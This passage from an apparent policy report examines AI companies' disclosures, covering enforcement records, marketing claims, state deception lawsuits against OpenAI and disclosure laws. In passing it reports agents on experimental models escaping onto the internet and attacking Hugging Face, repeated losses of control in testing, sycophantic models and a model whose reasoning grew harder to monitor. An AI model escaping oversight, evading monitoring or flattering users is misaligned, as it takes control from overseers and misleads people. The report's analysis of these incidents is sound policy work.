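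Since February 2025 Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming published a similar study of ChatGPT. Software classified the messages, so the researchers did not have to read them. They found that about 70% of messages were unrelated to work and people mostly wanted practical advice, information or help with writing.

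Such studies are good evidence about ordinary use, but they don't show most dangerous use. Alder's 100 dangerous conversations would be 0.001% of its total and would round to zero in a table that reports tenths of a percent. Clio's minimum group size, which protects privacy, also removes small clusters of unusual behavior from the published results. The categories can also mislead. If Van Rootselaar did present her questions as fiction, a study sorted by topic might have counted them as creative writing.

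Companies can publish figures on rare harms without exposing anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people. The estimate was rough because it depended on how well the software recognized such conversations, but it showed the public how large the problem was. OpenAI could make a similar estimate for threats of violence, which would supply much of the context missing from the figure of 200 referrals.

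### A card for a child-safety classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Companies already use hash matching to find copies of images that investigators have verified, while a classifier is meant to find new images. OpenAI also published a model card for the classifier, which showed that a company can document an enforcement tool almost as thoroughly as a model.

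Until then, outsiders knew very little about how well such classifiers worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that companies depended on a handful of classifiers whose makers published no model cards. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell helped invent model cards. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so independent researchers can't simply collect some to test the classifiers. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on restricted data from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that also runs the CyberTipline.

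The card reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. If the test images resemble real ones, the tool protects Black children much less than other children. Rodriguez and colleagues call the disparity a serious concern but credit OpenAI for publishing it. They also point out that no one can say whether competing classifiers are better or worse.

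A single average would have hidden this gap. The card also covers the trade-off between missing fewer images and raising more false alarms, so a company adopting the classifier can choose its own setting and decide when a person should check the result. Alder's investigators would need the same information about their filter.

The card documents a tool, though, so it is no substitute for an enforcement record.

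### Evasion and privacy

Publishing more about enforcement could help people evade it. If OpenAI disclosed the exact score at which its filter flags a conversation, and enough detail for people to estimate their own conversations' scores, they could reword their messages until they passed. Companies therefore have good reason to keep those settings secret.

That argument doesn't apply to most of the missing numbers. Knowing the share of last quarter's flags that were false alarms, the number of bans, or the share of appeals that succeeded wouldn't help anyone avoid being flagged.

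How much OpenAI should disclose about its rule for calling the police is harder to judge, because someone who learns that it reports imminent threats might stop mentioning dates. But OpenAI has already published the rule in outline, including that a user need not name a target, a means and a time. A slightly fuller version, with invented examples of threats that would and would not be reported, would probably help evaders only a little. It would also tell everyone else when their conversations could reach the police, which people who discuss their worst thoughts with a chatbot have a fair claim to know.

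Privacy is the more serious objection, and it applies mainly to making more referrals. When OpenAI explained in 2025 that it might report users to the police, Futurism reported that many were angry and that one complained the company was calling the police instead of fixing its product. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action over the review stage, in which two users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The article reports no court ruling on that claim, but human review does mean that strangers at OpenAI or a contractor read some private conversations.

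More referrals would also mean more mistakes. Under Alder's looser rule, the police would hear about 100 harmless people. Police visits would embarrass some of them and could endanger a few. Other people would learn from the news that ChatGPT reports users and stop confiding in it. That could be a loss for someone who was talking about violence instead of committing it, depending on how ChatGPT would have replied.

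After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has more to fear from reporting too few people to the police than from reporting too many. It faced 41 lawsuits and apologized publicly after failing to report one attacker, whereas a harmless person visited by the police seldom makes the news and may not learn who reported them. If OpenAI publishes only the number of referrals, an increase will look like diligence even if most of the new referrals are groundless.

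Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who make money from these safety systems examine them. He wants companies to have a legal duty to report violent threats. This would prevent some silent refusals but probably also push companies toward the looser rule, so privacy advocates should want error rates at least as much as safety advocates do. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. OpenAI would need the police to report their findings, and some cases would stay unclear for years, but even an incomplete figure would be better than a count of referrals alone.

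OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing ban counts or a breakdown of referrals by country.

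## Marketing claims about capability and safety

ChatGPT's users learn about the product from advertisements, social media posts and launch announcements, and few will ever read a Community Safety Report or a system card. Some of the marketing claims come from test results in a system card, but they tend to be simpler and more flattering than the results themselves.

### From a test to an advertisement

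Suppose Alder tests its model on 400 multiple-choice questions about US federal income tax. The model gets 92% right at the highest reasoning setting with a calculator, and 78% at the default setting without one. Alder reports both figures in the model card and advises people not to rely on the model for their own tax returns, and other departments then start using the result.

| Where the claim appears | What Alder tells people | What it leaves out |
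|---|---|---|
| System card | 92% (±3 points) on 400 multiple-choice federal tax questions, at the highest setting with a calculator; 78% at the default setting | Nothing important |
| Launch announcement | "92% on tax questions" | The setting, the calculator, the lower score, the type of question |
| Sales page | "Expert-level tax help" | The error rate |
| Video advertisement | A shopkeeper types in a question about her tax return, gets an answer and goes home early | Any sign that the answer could be wrong, and the advice not to use the model this way |

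A real shopkeeper who sees the video and opens the free app gets the default setting. If a million people like her each asked one question as hard as those in the test, about 220,000 would get a wrong answer. Many will ask about state sales tax, which Alder never tested. None of the numbers Alder published is false, but its marketing staff, unlike its researchers, wrote for people who wouldn't check the details.

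OpenAI tests capability at the highest reasoning settings, which is a sensible precaution when assessing how dangerous a model could be. In an advertisement, the same figure would overstate what most customers get, since they use lower settings.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, people overlooked which version of the model had earned its score on LMArena, a popular leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

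Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick, one of its two new open models, had a rating of 1417, enough for second place. It attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", and said in small print on its website that it had optimized this version "for conversationality". Developers could not download this version. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis, which voters apparently liked.

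LMArena responded within days, writing that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so that people could read the answers themselves, and promised to update its policies to make its evaluations fair and reproducible. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, behind models that were many months old.

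Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. But Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. Even if all 27 were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. With a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer. That is a reasonable use of a leaderboard if the developer then releases the winning version.

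### The legal test for deception

Meta had partly disclosed the difference between the versions, so it is debatable whether its announcement was legally deceptive. The FTC set out the usual American test in a 1983 policy statement, and many states use a similar one. Under the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do.

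A company's marketing can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. It can deceive people with a picture, or by leaving out a fact that changes the meaning of the rest. Regulators judge the overall impression, so small print or a warning in another document often won't make up for a misleading headline. If a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, such as teenagers or people who are ill, regulators judge it by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

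A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. Obvious boasts, such as a café's claim to serve the world's best coffee, are exempt because reasonable customers don't expect proof of them.

Alder's video could well fail this test. It suggests that the app can handle an ordinary tax return, and a shopkeeper would want to know that the app gets more than one question in five wrong. The accurate card would be a weak defense because she would have no reason to look for it. Meta is in a better position because it was addressing software developers, who read such announcements more closely, and it put the words "experimental chat version" in the same sentence as the rating. Even so, many developers took 1417 to be the rating of the model they were downloading.

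### Workado's 98%

Meta's number was at least a real result for a real model. The FTC brought a case against Workado, a small company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, over a number that had much less evidence to support it.

Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate and told customers it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing. In independent tests on general-purpose text, the tool was right 53% of the time.

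Guessing would be right about half the time if half the texts were AI-written. An editor who checked 100 articles would expect two mistakes based on the advertisement but get about 47, some of which could lead to false accusations against writers. Workado's advertising was most likely to mislead the buyers it described, people checking blog posts and other everyday text.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

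The order included no fine. The FTC usually can't impose civil penalties for a first deceptive claim, although breaking a final order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. The agency can sometimes get money in a settlement, as it did from DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

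These were fairly easy cases. Workado had put a number in its advertisements, and someone could test the tool and get a different number. It is much harder to measure whether a tool is "safe".

### The state suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main allegation is that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe, especially when it addressed parents. The states also allege that it falsely calls ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable".

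Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states object to advertisements and also accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety. The states cite its nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, its pledge of computing power for safety research, which it allegedly did not keep, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said suing separately let each state use its own consumer fraud law. Her Kansas counterpart, Kris Kobach, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 bills, most of which had not received a committee vote.

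Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) goes through the disputed claims one by one. It opens with a screenshot of the line "Built with safety in mind" from ChatGPT's page on parental controls, as Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) describes. The state's lawyers respond, "Not so." The table lists the main statements they attack. The right-hand column is an assessment of how a court could check each statement and is not part of Florida's case.

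| OpenAI's statement or advertisement | How a court could check it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "Built with safety in mind" | With difficulty, since this describes an intention |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | With difficulty, for the same reason |
| Posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | By testing teenagers' accounts, once the court has decided how safe is safe enough |
| Campaigns in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business | Task by task, using error rates |
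| Posts that encourage people to use ChatGPT to manage their health | By measuring errors on health questions |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks | By repeating the test |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Partly: "Ph.D. level" sounds measurable, but the rest is a boast |

Florida's strongest point is probably its lawyers' claim that the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. ChatGPT displays a short notice that it can make mistakes, so OpenAI will presumably argue that users find out soon enough. But a farmer may have paid for a subscription by then, and the notice doesn't state how often the mistakes occur or whether they are worse for crop diseases than for spelling.

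OpenAI's claim about data science shows how easily even a company's critics can leave out the details of a test. The original sentence began by naming the test, a benchmark called DSBench. Florida's lawyers start their quotation after the name, which makes the claim sound broader than it was. To argue that ChatGPT is unreliable, they also cite a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. That figure is worrying for anyone who gets news from a chatbot, but neither the study nor DSBench measures the quality of farm advice.

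OpenAI's reply to the October suits focused on children. In a statement that appears in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. "Industry-leading" is another marketing claim that would need to be tested. OpenAI also said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

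The reply answers some of the states' rhetoric. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) quotes West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, as saying ChatGPT had "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide. That is too strong, since OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August with extra protections on this subject. However, Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

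Fortune also noted that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August. If so, the states could still seek penalties for what OpenAI told parents in 2025, because a later improvement doesn't make an earlier statement true. The timing would matter more to what a court orders OpenAI to change now.

Arkansas wants OpenAI to pay $10,000 per violation, and double that amount where the person harmed was elderly or had a disability (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 users as one violation, the basic fine would be $1 billion, though courts have considerable freedom in how they count violations.

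Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. It further asks the court to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. Whatever their merits, these measures go far beyond correcting a misleading advertisement, and a county judge deciding a consumer case is poorly placed to supervise AI research.

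Texas sued OpenAI on October 23 and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. In November, the Oregon Department of Justice announced a $2.035 billion claim in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California sued the same month over what it called deceptive safety claims. Florida and the eight other states that sued in October bring the total to at least 12 states.

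### Claims about conduct

California's suit against OpenAI shows most clearly how deception law can cover how a company deploys a model as well as the model itself. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on an incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

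A court can judge OpenAI's public claim about its monitoring by comparing it with the company's logs, alerts and staff records from July, without deciding how dangerous the models were. It could do the same for a company that advertised round-the-clock review of abuse but had no staff working at weekends.

Rules on model documents rarely cover marketing claims. They specify what a developer must publish about a model, so a developer can comply by publishing an accurate model card even if its sales staff promise something else. Deception law covers whatever a company tells its customers, in any medium, and applies to small sellers such as Workado as well as to leading laboratories. Frontier AI laws also ban some false statements, but they apply to far fewer companies.

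States suing under deception law also have less to prove than the families suing over Tumbler Ridge, who have to show what caused a death. A state can win by showing that a statement was likely to mislead people about something important to them, even if it can't connect the statement to a particular injury.

The main weakness of deception law is that it depends heavily on what a company chooses to say. Suppose one company, Alder, advertises that it investigates suspicious accounts, but its six investigators fall a month behind. Alder then has a legal problem. A second company, Birch, keeps no logs but may have no legal problem, because it has never mentioned monitoring. A state could argue that Birch's silence is misleading, but it would have to show that customers reasonably assumed Birch was monitoring accounts.

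### The price of candor

If a company's own statements can become evidence against it, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer of them. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states' October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. The suits also treat the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence of manipulation, and OpenAI's frank explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o is an obvious source for that argument. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the Texas complaint opens with an old remark by Sam Altman that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

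A candid card can also increase the penalty if the company loses in court. *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that the state can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its statute, and that a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a company reports in June that its model handles many conversations about self-harm badly, it will struggle to argue that it didn't know this when it told parents in July that the product was safe.

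A careful card is more of an advantage for claims about capability. The company needs evidence before it advertises a figure, and the card shows that it has some. Alder could defend "92% on tax questions" much better than Workado could defend 98%, provided Alder also mentioned the setting and the calculator. The danger comes mostly from pairing a candid card with reassuring advertisements about safety. The company controls both, so it could keep the card and tone down the advertisements.

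A developer may prefer to cut its pages about failures rather than its advertisements, because advertisements bring in more customers. Wan and colleagues suggested that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from publishing risks, but they wrote before the state lawsuits, so their findings can't show what effect those suits have had.

There is little sign so far that OpenAI has stopped disclosing incidents. On the day of the October suits, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said it would keep sharing details of cases in which its AI had misbehaved, according to Stan. It seems to have been less open with California. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI admitted to their office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. They use the admission against OpenAI in the same document in which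 they complain that it did not disclose enough. This is one side's account of a legal dispute, and a company under subpoena has ordinary reasons to hand over as little as it can.

Under US evidence law, a customer who falls on a shop's broken step generally can't use the shop's later repair to prove negligence, because shops might otherwise leave steps broken. Legislators could give similar protection to risks that a developer reports promptly and in good faith, so that the report alone would not count as proof of wrongdoing. The protection should not extend to advertisements, so a developer that reported a serious fault in its model card and then told parents the product was safe would still have to defend that claim.

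## Why model documents are published and records of conduct are not

Anthropic published 319 pages about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released them. Its enforcement record in the Transparency Index consists of three totals (bans, appeals and reversals) with no dates. Companies may have commercial reasons for this difference, or records of conduct may cost too much to keep. Privacy and security may rule out publishing them, or the industry may just be used to documenting models. The explanation matters because a law can change a habit fairly easily, but it can't make a company publish figures that only its customers have, and it shouldn't make one publish figures that endanger people.

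### Sales, lawsuits and trade secrets

Good test results help a company sell its models. Wan and colleagues note that investors, journalists and customers use published results to decide which models are best, so a company that publishes none gives its rivals an advantage. Terms of use are also useful to a company because they set out who is liable for what, which helps it defend itself in court. All 13 companies in the index published theirs.

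An enforcement record is less useful to the company. Suppose Alder reports that it closed 400 accounts for fraud last year and took nine days on average to do it. Few customers would choose Alder for that reason, but a pensioner who lost her savings to one of them on the sixth day could use the figure to argue that Alder was slow. If she sued Birch, which kept no records, her lawyer would have much less evidence. Fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage a company from keeping records as well as from publishing them.

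The companies themselves more often cite trade secrets. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantages. Google withheld information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons. It argued that figures on computing power, combined with a model's architecture and a summary of its training data, could reveal its methods to competitors. For some questions about distribution channels and effects on society, it said that these things are complicated to measure.

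Google's argument for secrecy was thus mainly about how it builds models. A company could also hide its customer list or its sales through each cloud to protect trade secrets, since the FTC found that such figures interest competitors. But that wouldn't explain hiding the share of appeals that succeed, which would hardly help a rival build a better model.

Liability explains more of the missing records, but companies in similar legal positions still behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products under the same laws, and they got the same result on 85 of the index's 100 indicators. Yet Anthropic published totals for its bans and appeals, while OpenAI's published counts leave out most breaches of its usage policy. Lawsuits can also lead to disclosure. When OpenAI gave a figure for its police referrals in October 2026, it already faced dozens of suits over Tumbler Ridge and pressure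 from Canada, both because of information it had not disclosed.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, that openness about safety can protect careful companies from lawsuits if outsiders verify the information. They contrast this with the tobacco industry, which paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty even though its own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

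The tobacco case also shows why secrecy is tempting. The companies were funding those statements in 1954, 44 years before the settlement, and few of the executives who approved them can still have been in charge when the companies settled.

### What a record costs

A company writes a system card once per model but has to record its conduct every day. Companies now release models so often that this difference is smaller than it sounds. Anthropic, for example, published long cards in both June and September 2026.

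Most of the work of producing an enforcement record is the enforcement itself. Alder's reviewers would need about 840 hours a week, or nearly 11,000 hours a quarter, to read every flag its filter raises. Once they have logged their decisions, Alder has the number of flags, the share that were false alarms and the number of accounts it closed. An analyst who spent 40 hours each quarter checking these figures and putting them in a table would add less than half a percent to the work. Birch would have to start monitoring its users before it could count anything. The work involved can therefore explain why a company that doesn't monitor its users has nothing to publish, but it doesn't explain why companies that already do so publish so little.

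Some figures are hard to compile because other organizations hold them. A developer that sells through three cloud providers and a chain of software firms would need all of them to count bans the same way. Even so, nearly any developer could state which figures it lacks and who has them, so that a regulator would at least know whom to ask.

### What privacy and security rule out

No company should publish the private conversations its reviewers read, and even a small count can identify someone. If OpenAI had broken down its 200 referrals by country and listed one case in Brazil, readers could have connected it to the farmer in the news. A company can reduce this risk by combining countries with few cases or publishing the breakdown a year later.

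Security is a good reason to hide the exact settings of a filter, but it rarely requires complete silence. One question in the index covers an especially sensitive subject, how companies keep thieves from copying their model weights. Of the 16 companies that had made commitments on this to the Biden administration, 11 had still published nothing at the end of 2024 about how they were keeping those commitments. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies described their measures in enough detail to earn the point. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The two groups of companies aren't identical, but Wan and colleagues report that the index prompted some of the new disclosures.

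The companies could answer because the question asked for a general description rather than the layout of their defenses. Questions about enforcement could be equally general.

### The habit of documenting models

Mitchell and colleagues presented the model card at a research conference, and it still resembles a scientific paper. Researchers who fill in a model card have no particular reason to think about how many customers their company banned.

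Social media companies, by contrast, regularly report how they enforce their rules on what people post. Wan and colleagues drew on such reports when they wrote their questions about usage policies, and they cite Meta's report on enforcement of its community standards as an example. Yet in the index, Meta scored no points on whether it describes how it enforces the rules for its AI models or whether it publishes statistics on that enforcement.

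Meta has long published enforcement data for another of its businesses, so it already knew how to collect such figures and present them. It can't see what people do with downloaded copies of Llama, which excuses part of the omission, but it also runs its own AI assistant. Habit may explain why nobody thought to include ban counts in the first model cards, but not why Meta still doesn't publish enforcement data for its AI business.

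### IBM, its customers and its competitors

IBM's score of 95 is strong evidence that companies could publish much more than they do. In most groups of downstream indicators, at least one company earned all the points and at least one earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices explain more of this variation than outside constraints do.

IBM may, however, have chosen openness because its customers wanted it. A bank that builds a product on IBM's Granite model takes on some of the model's risks, and its lawyers may ask where the training data came from. IBM advertises to such buyers with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust." The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30, and Meta and Midjourney, which sell mainly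 to consumers, average 22.5.

The same pattern appears in the indicators closest to conduct. On average, the four business sellers earned 55% of the points for usage data and 61% for impact, compared with 11% and 12% for the seven mixed sellers. But four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, earned none of the impact points. Another company declined to take part in the index, saying this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers. Demand from business customers probably helps, but it doesn't reliably produce disclosure.

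IBM probably also has less to hide, because Granite doesn't have hundreds of millions of people confiding in it. A record of its dangerous conversations would likely be short. IBM's example shows that a developer can publish what it spends on training, but not that OpenAI could publish a candid account of violent threats without consequences. Anthropic's ban totals are better evidence on that question because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for many of the same users.

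The largest developers' scores are closer together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest the companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

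Most of the missing records of conduct are probably unpublished because publishing them brings a company some risk and little reward. Cost and privacy do limit what a company can disclose, but most large developers disclose much less than those limits allow.

### Whether model documents relieve the pressure

Better system cards could make the problem worse if they satisfy people who would otherwise ask about conduct. A legislator who asks how a company handles fraud might receive 300 pages about its model and assume they contain the answer. Critics of technology companies call this transparency-washing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that transparency-washing can help large companies by creating an illusion of change. The paper also warns that enforcing disclosure rules can take regulators' time away from worse practices, a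 concern drawn from research on restaurant grades.

Cigarette warnings are a clearer example of a mild disclosure taking the place of a stronger one. In 1966, US regulation first required a warning on cigarette packs, one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies had lobbied for this line instead of something stronger and had fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packs. Weaker federal rules also overrode states' efforts to go further.

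There is much less evidence on AI companies. In the index, companies that disclosed more about their models' risks also disclosed more about how people use them. If model documents replaced records of conduct, they should have disclosed less. The four companies that tested their model's risks and published the results at release (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned on average 45% of the points for usage data and 50% for impact. The other nine averaged 16% and 19%.

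This is only weak evidence against the theory, because some companies may be more open about everything. The scores also can't show what the public would have demanded without system cards. Candid documents can even increase the pressure on a company, as OpenAI found when states used its admissions in their lawsuits.

If system cards do displace other disclosures, lawmakers may be more responsible than readers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, and a system card with the required information counts as that report. This saves duplicate work, but it also makes a document about models the legal requirement, so anyone who wants regular reports on conduct has to persuade the legislature to require them separately.

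### Three disclosure fallacies

Laws that require disclosure often achieve less than their supporters hoped. Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in laws on AI training data that each cause such a shortfall. Their main examples are the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

The specification gap arises when a law requires information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. A woman who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her personal data would need to check the dataset for her own records. The laws require only a general description of the dataset, perhaps with a statement that it includes personal information. Disclosure about conduct has almost the same problem. If a law is supposed to reduce fraud, a usage policy that forbids fraud won't show whether the law is working. A regulator would need to know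 how many cases the company found, how long they lasted and how many it learned about only from victims.

Even a well-designed disclosure requirement fails if nobody checks that the disclosures are accurate. Many advocates of AI disclosure take nutrition labels as their model, but Shen and colleagues show how poorly US agencies have policed those labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

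The penalties in AB 2013 are also weak. A violation can cost up to $2,500, while an honest statement about copyrighted books could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. Shen and colleagues warn that a developer might rationally decide to break the disclosure law.

A company that fears lawsuits over its conduct has a similar reason to stay silent, but regulators could check some records of conduct more easily than claims about training data. It is very hard to tell from a model's answers what its developer left out of a data summary. But the FBI knows which referrals it received from OpenAI, and a cloud company knows how long it stores prompts, so a regulator could compare their records with the developer's. This comparison wouldn't show how many dangerous users a developer missed, because nobody would have a record of them.

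Even useful, accurate information leaves an impact gap, because someone has to understand it, have an alternative and act in a way that changes the company's behavior. Shen and colleagues point out that US home loans can involve 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. Alternatives are also scarce in AI, because most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can.

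Developers and hosts differ more in their conduct than in their data, so disclosing conduct could do more good. If a hospital knew that one host investigates flags within a day and another takes a month, it could choose the faster one. But companies can game conduct figures too. When US food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. Publishing counts of police referrals could encourage similar over-reporting.

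Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules to inform journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can explain the information to everyone else. Their paper supports much of what the index and the California report conclude, but these sources aren't fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani worked on all three. He also helped write the EU's code for AI developers.

### The duties in four laws

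The EU AI Act covers foundation models as "general-purpose AI models," and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how their developers can comply. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, *A. 9449*, copies much of SB 53, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's *SB243* regulates companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. The table lists the main disclosure duties in these laws.

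| Law | What a company must disclose | Who receives it | Model or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of its training data | The public | Model |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including test results | The EU's AI Office on request; businesses that build on the model get a version | Mostly model |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, for the most powerful models | The AI Office | Both |
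| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Further documents, and access for the office's own tests | The AI Office | Both |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Conduct (rules) |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Mostly model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Summaries of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, usually every three months | A state office, in confidence | Conduct |
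| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Both |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Both |
| RAISE Act | Owners, addresses and contacts, at least every two years | The same New York office | Neither |
| SB 243 | Procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts | The public and California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Conduct (rules) |
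| SB 243 | The yearly number of referrals to crisis services | The Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Conduct (record) |

SB 243 is the only row in which a company gives the public its own count of something it did after release, the number of crisis referrals it made. Several other duties cover conduct, but the information they require either goes to a regulator or consists of rules.

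### Europe's AI Office

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

These powers extend to conduct. The technical documentation must include the usage policy and how the developer distributes the model, and the office can request any further information it needs to check compliance. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. But the public may never see most of this. Wan and colleagues write that the Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation they prepare.

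Developers also have considerable influence over what the office sees. Those that sign the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. According to Martino Lena, the Code specifies the stages of development at which companies must disclose something but mostly lets them decide what is relevant. In her example from the GPT-6 Astra card, when Astra refused a request during a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as able but unwilling to help. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but presented it in the card as if it were an ordinary technical detail.

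Her other examples are closer to conduct. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Anthropic decided not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

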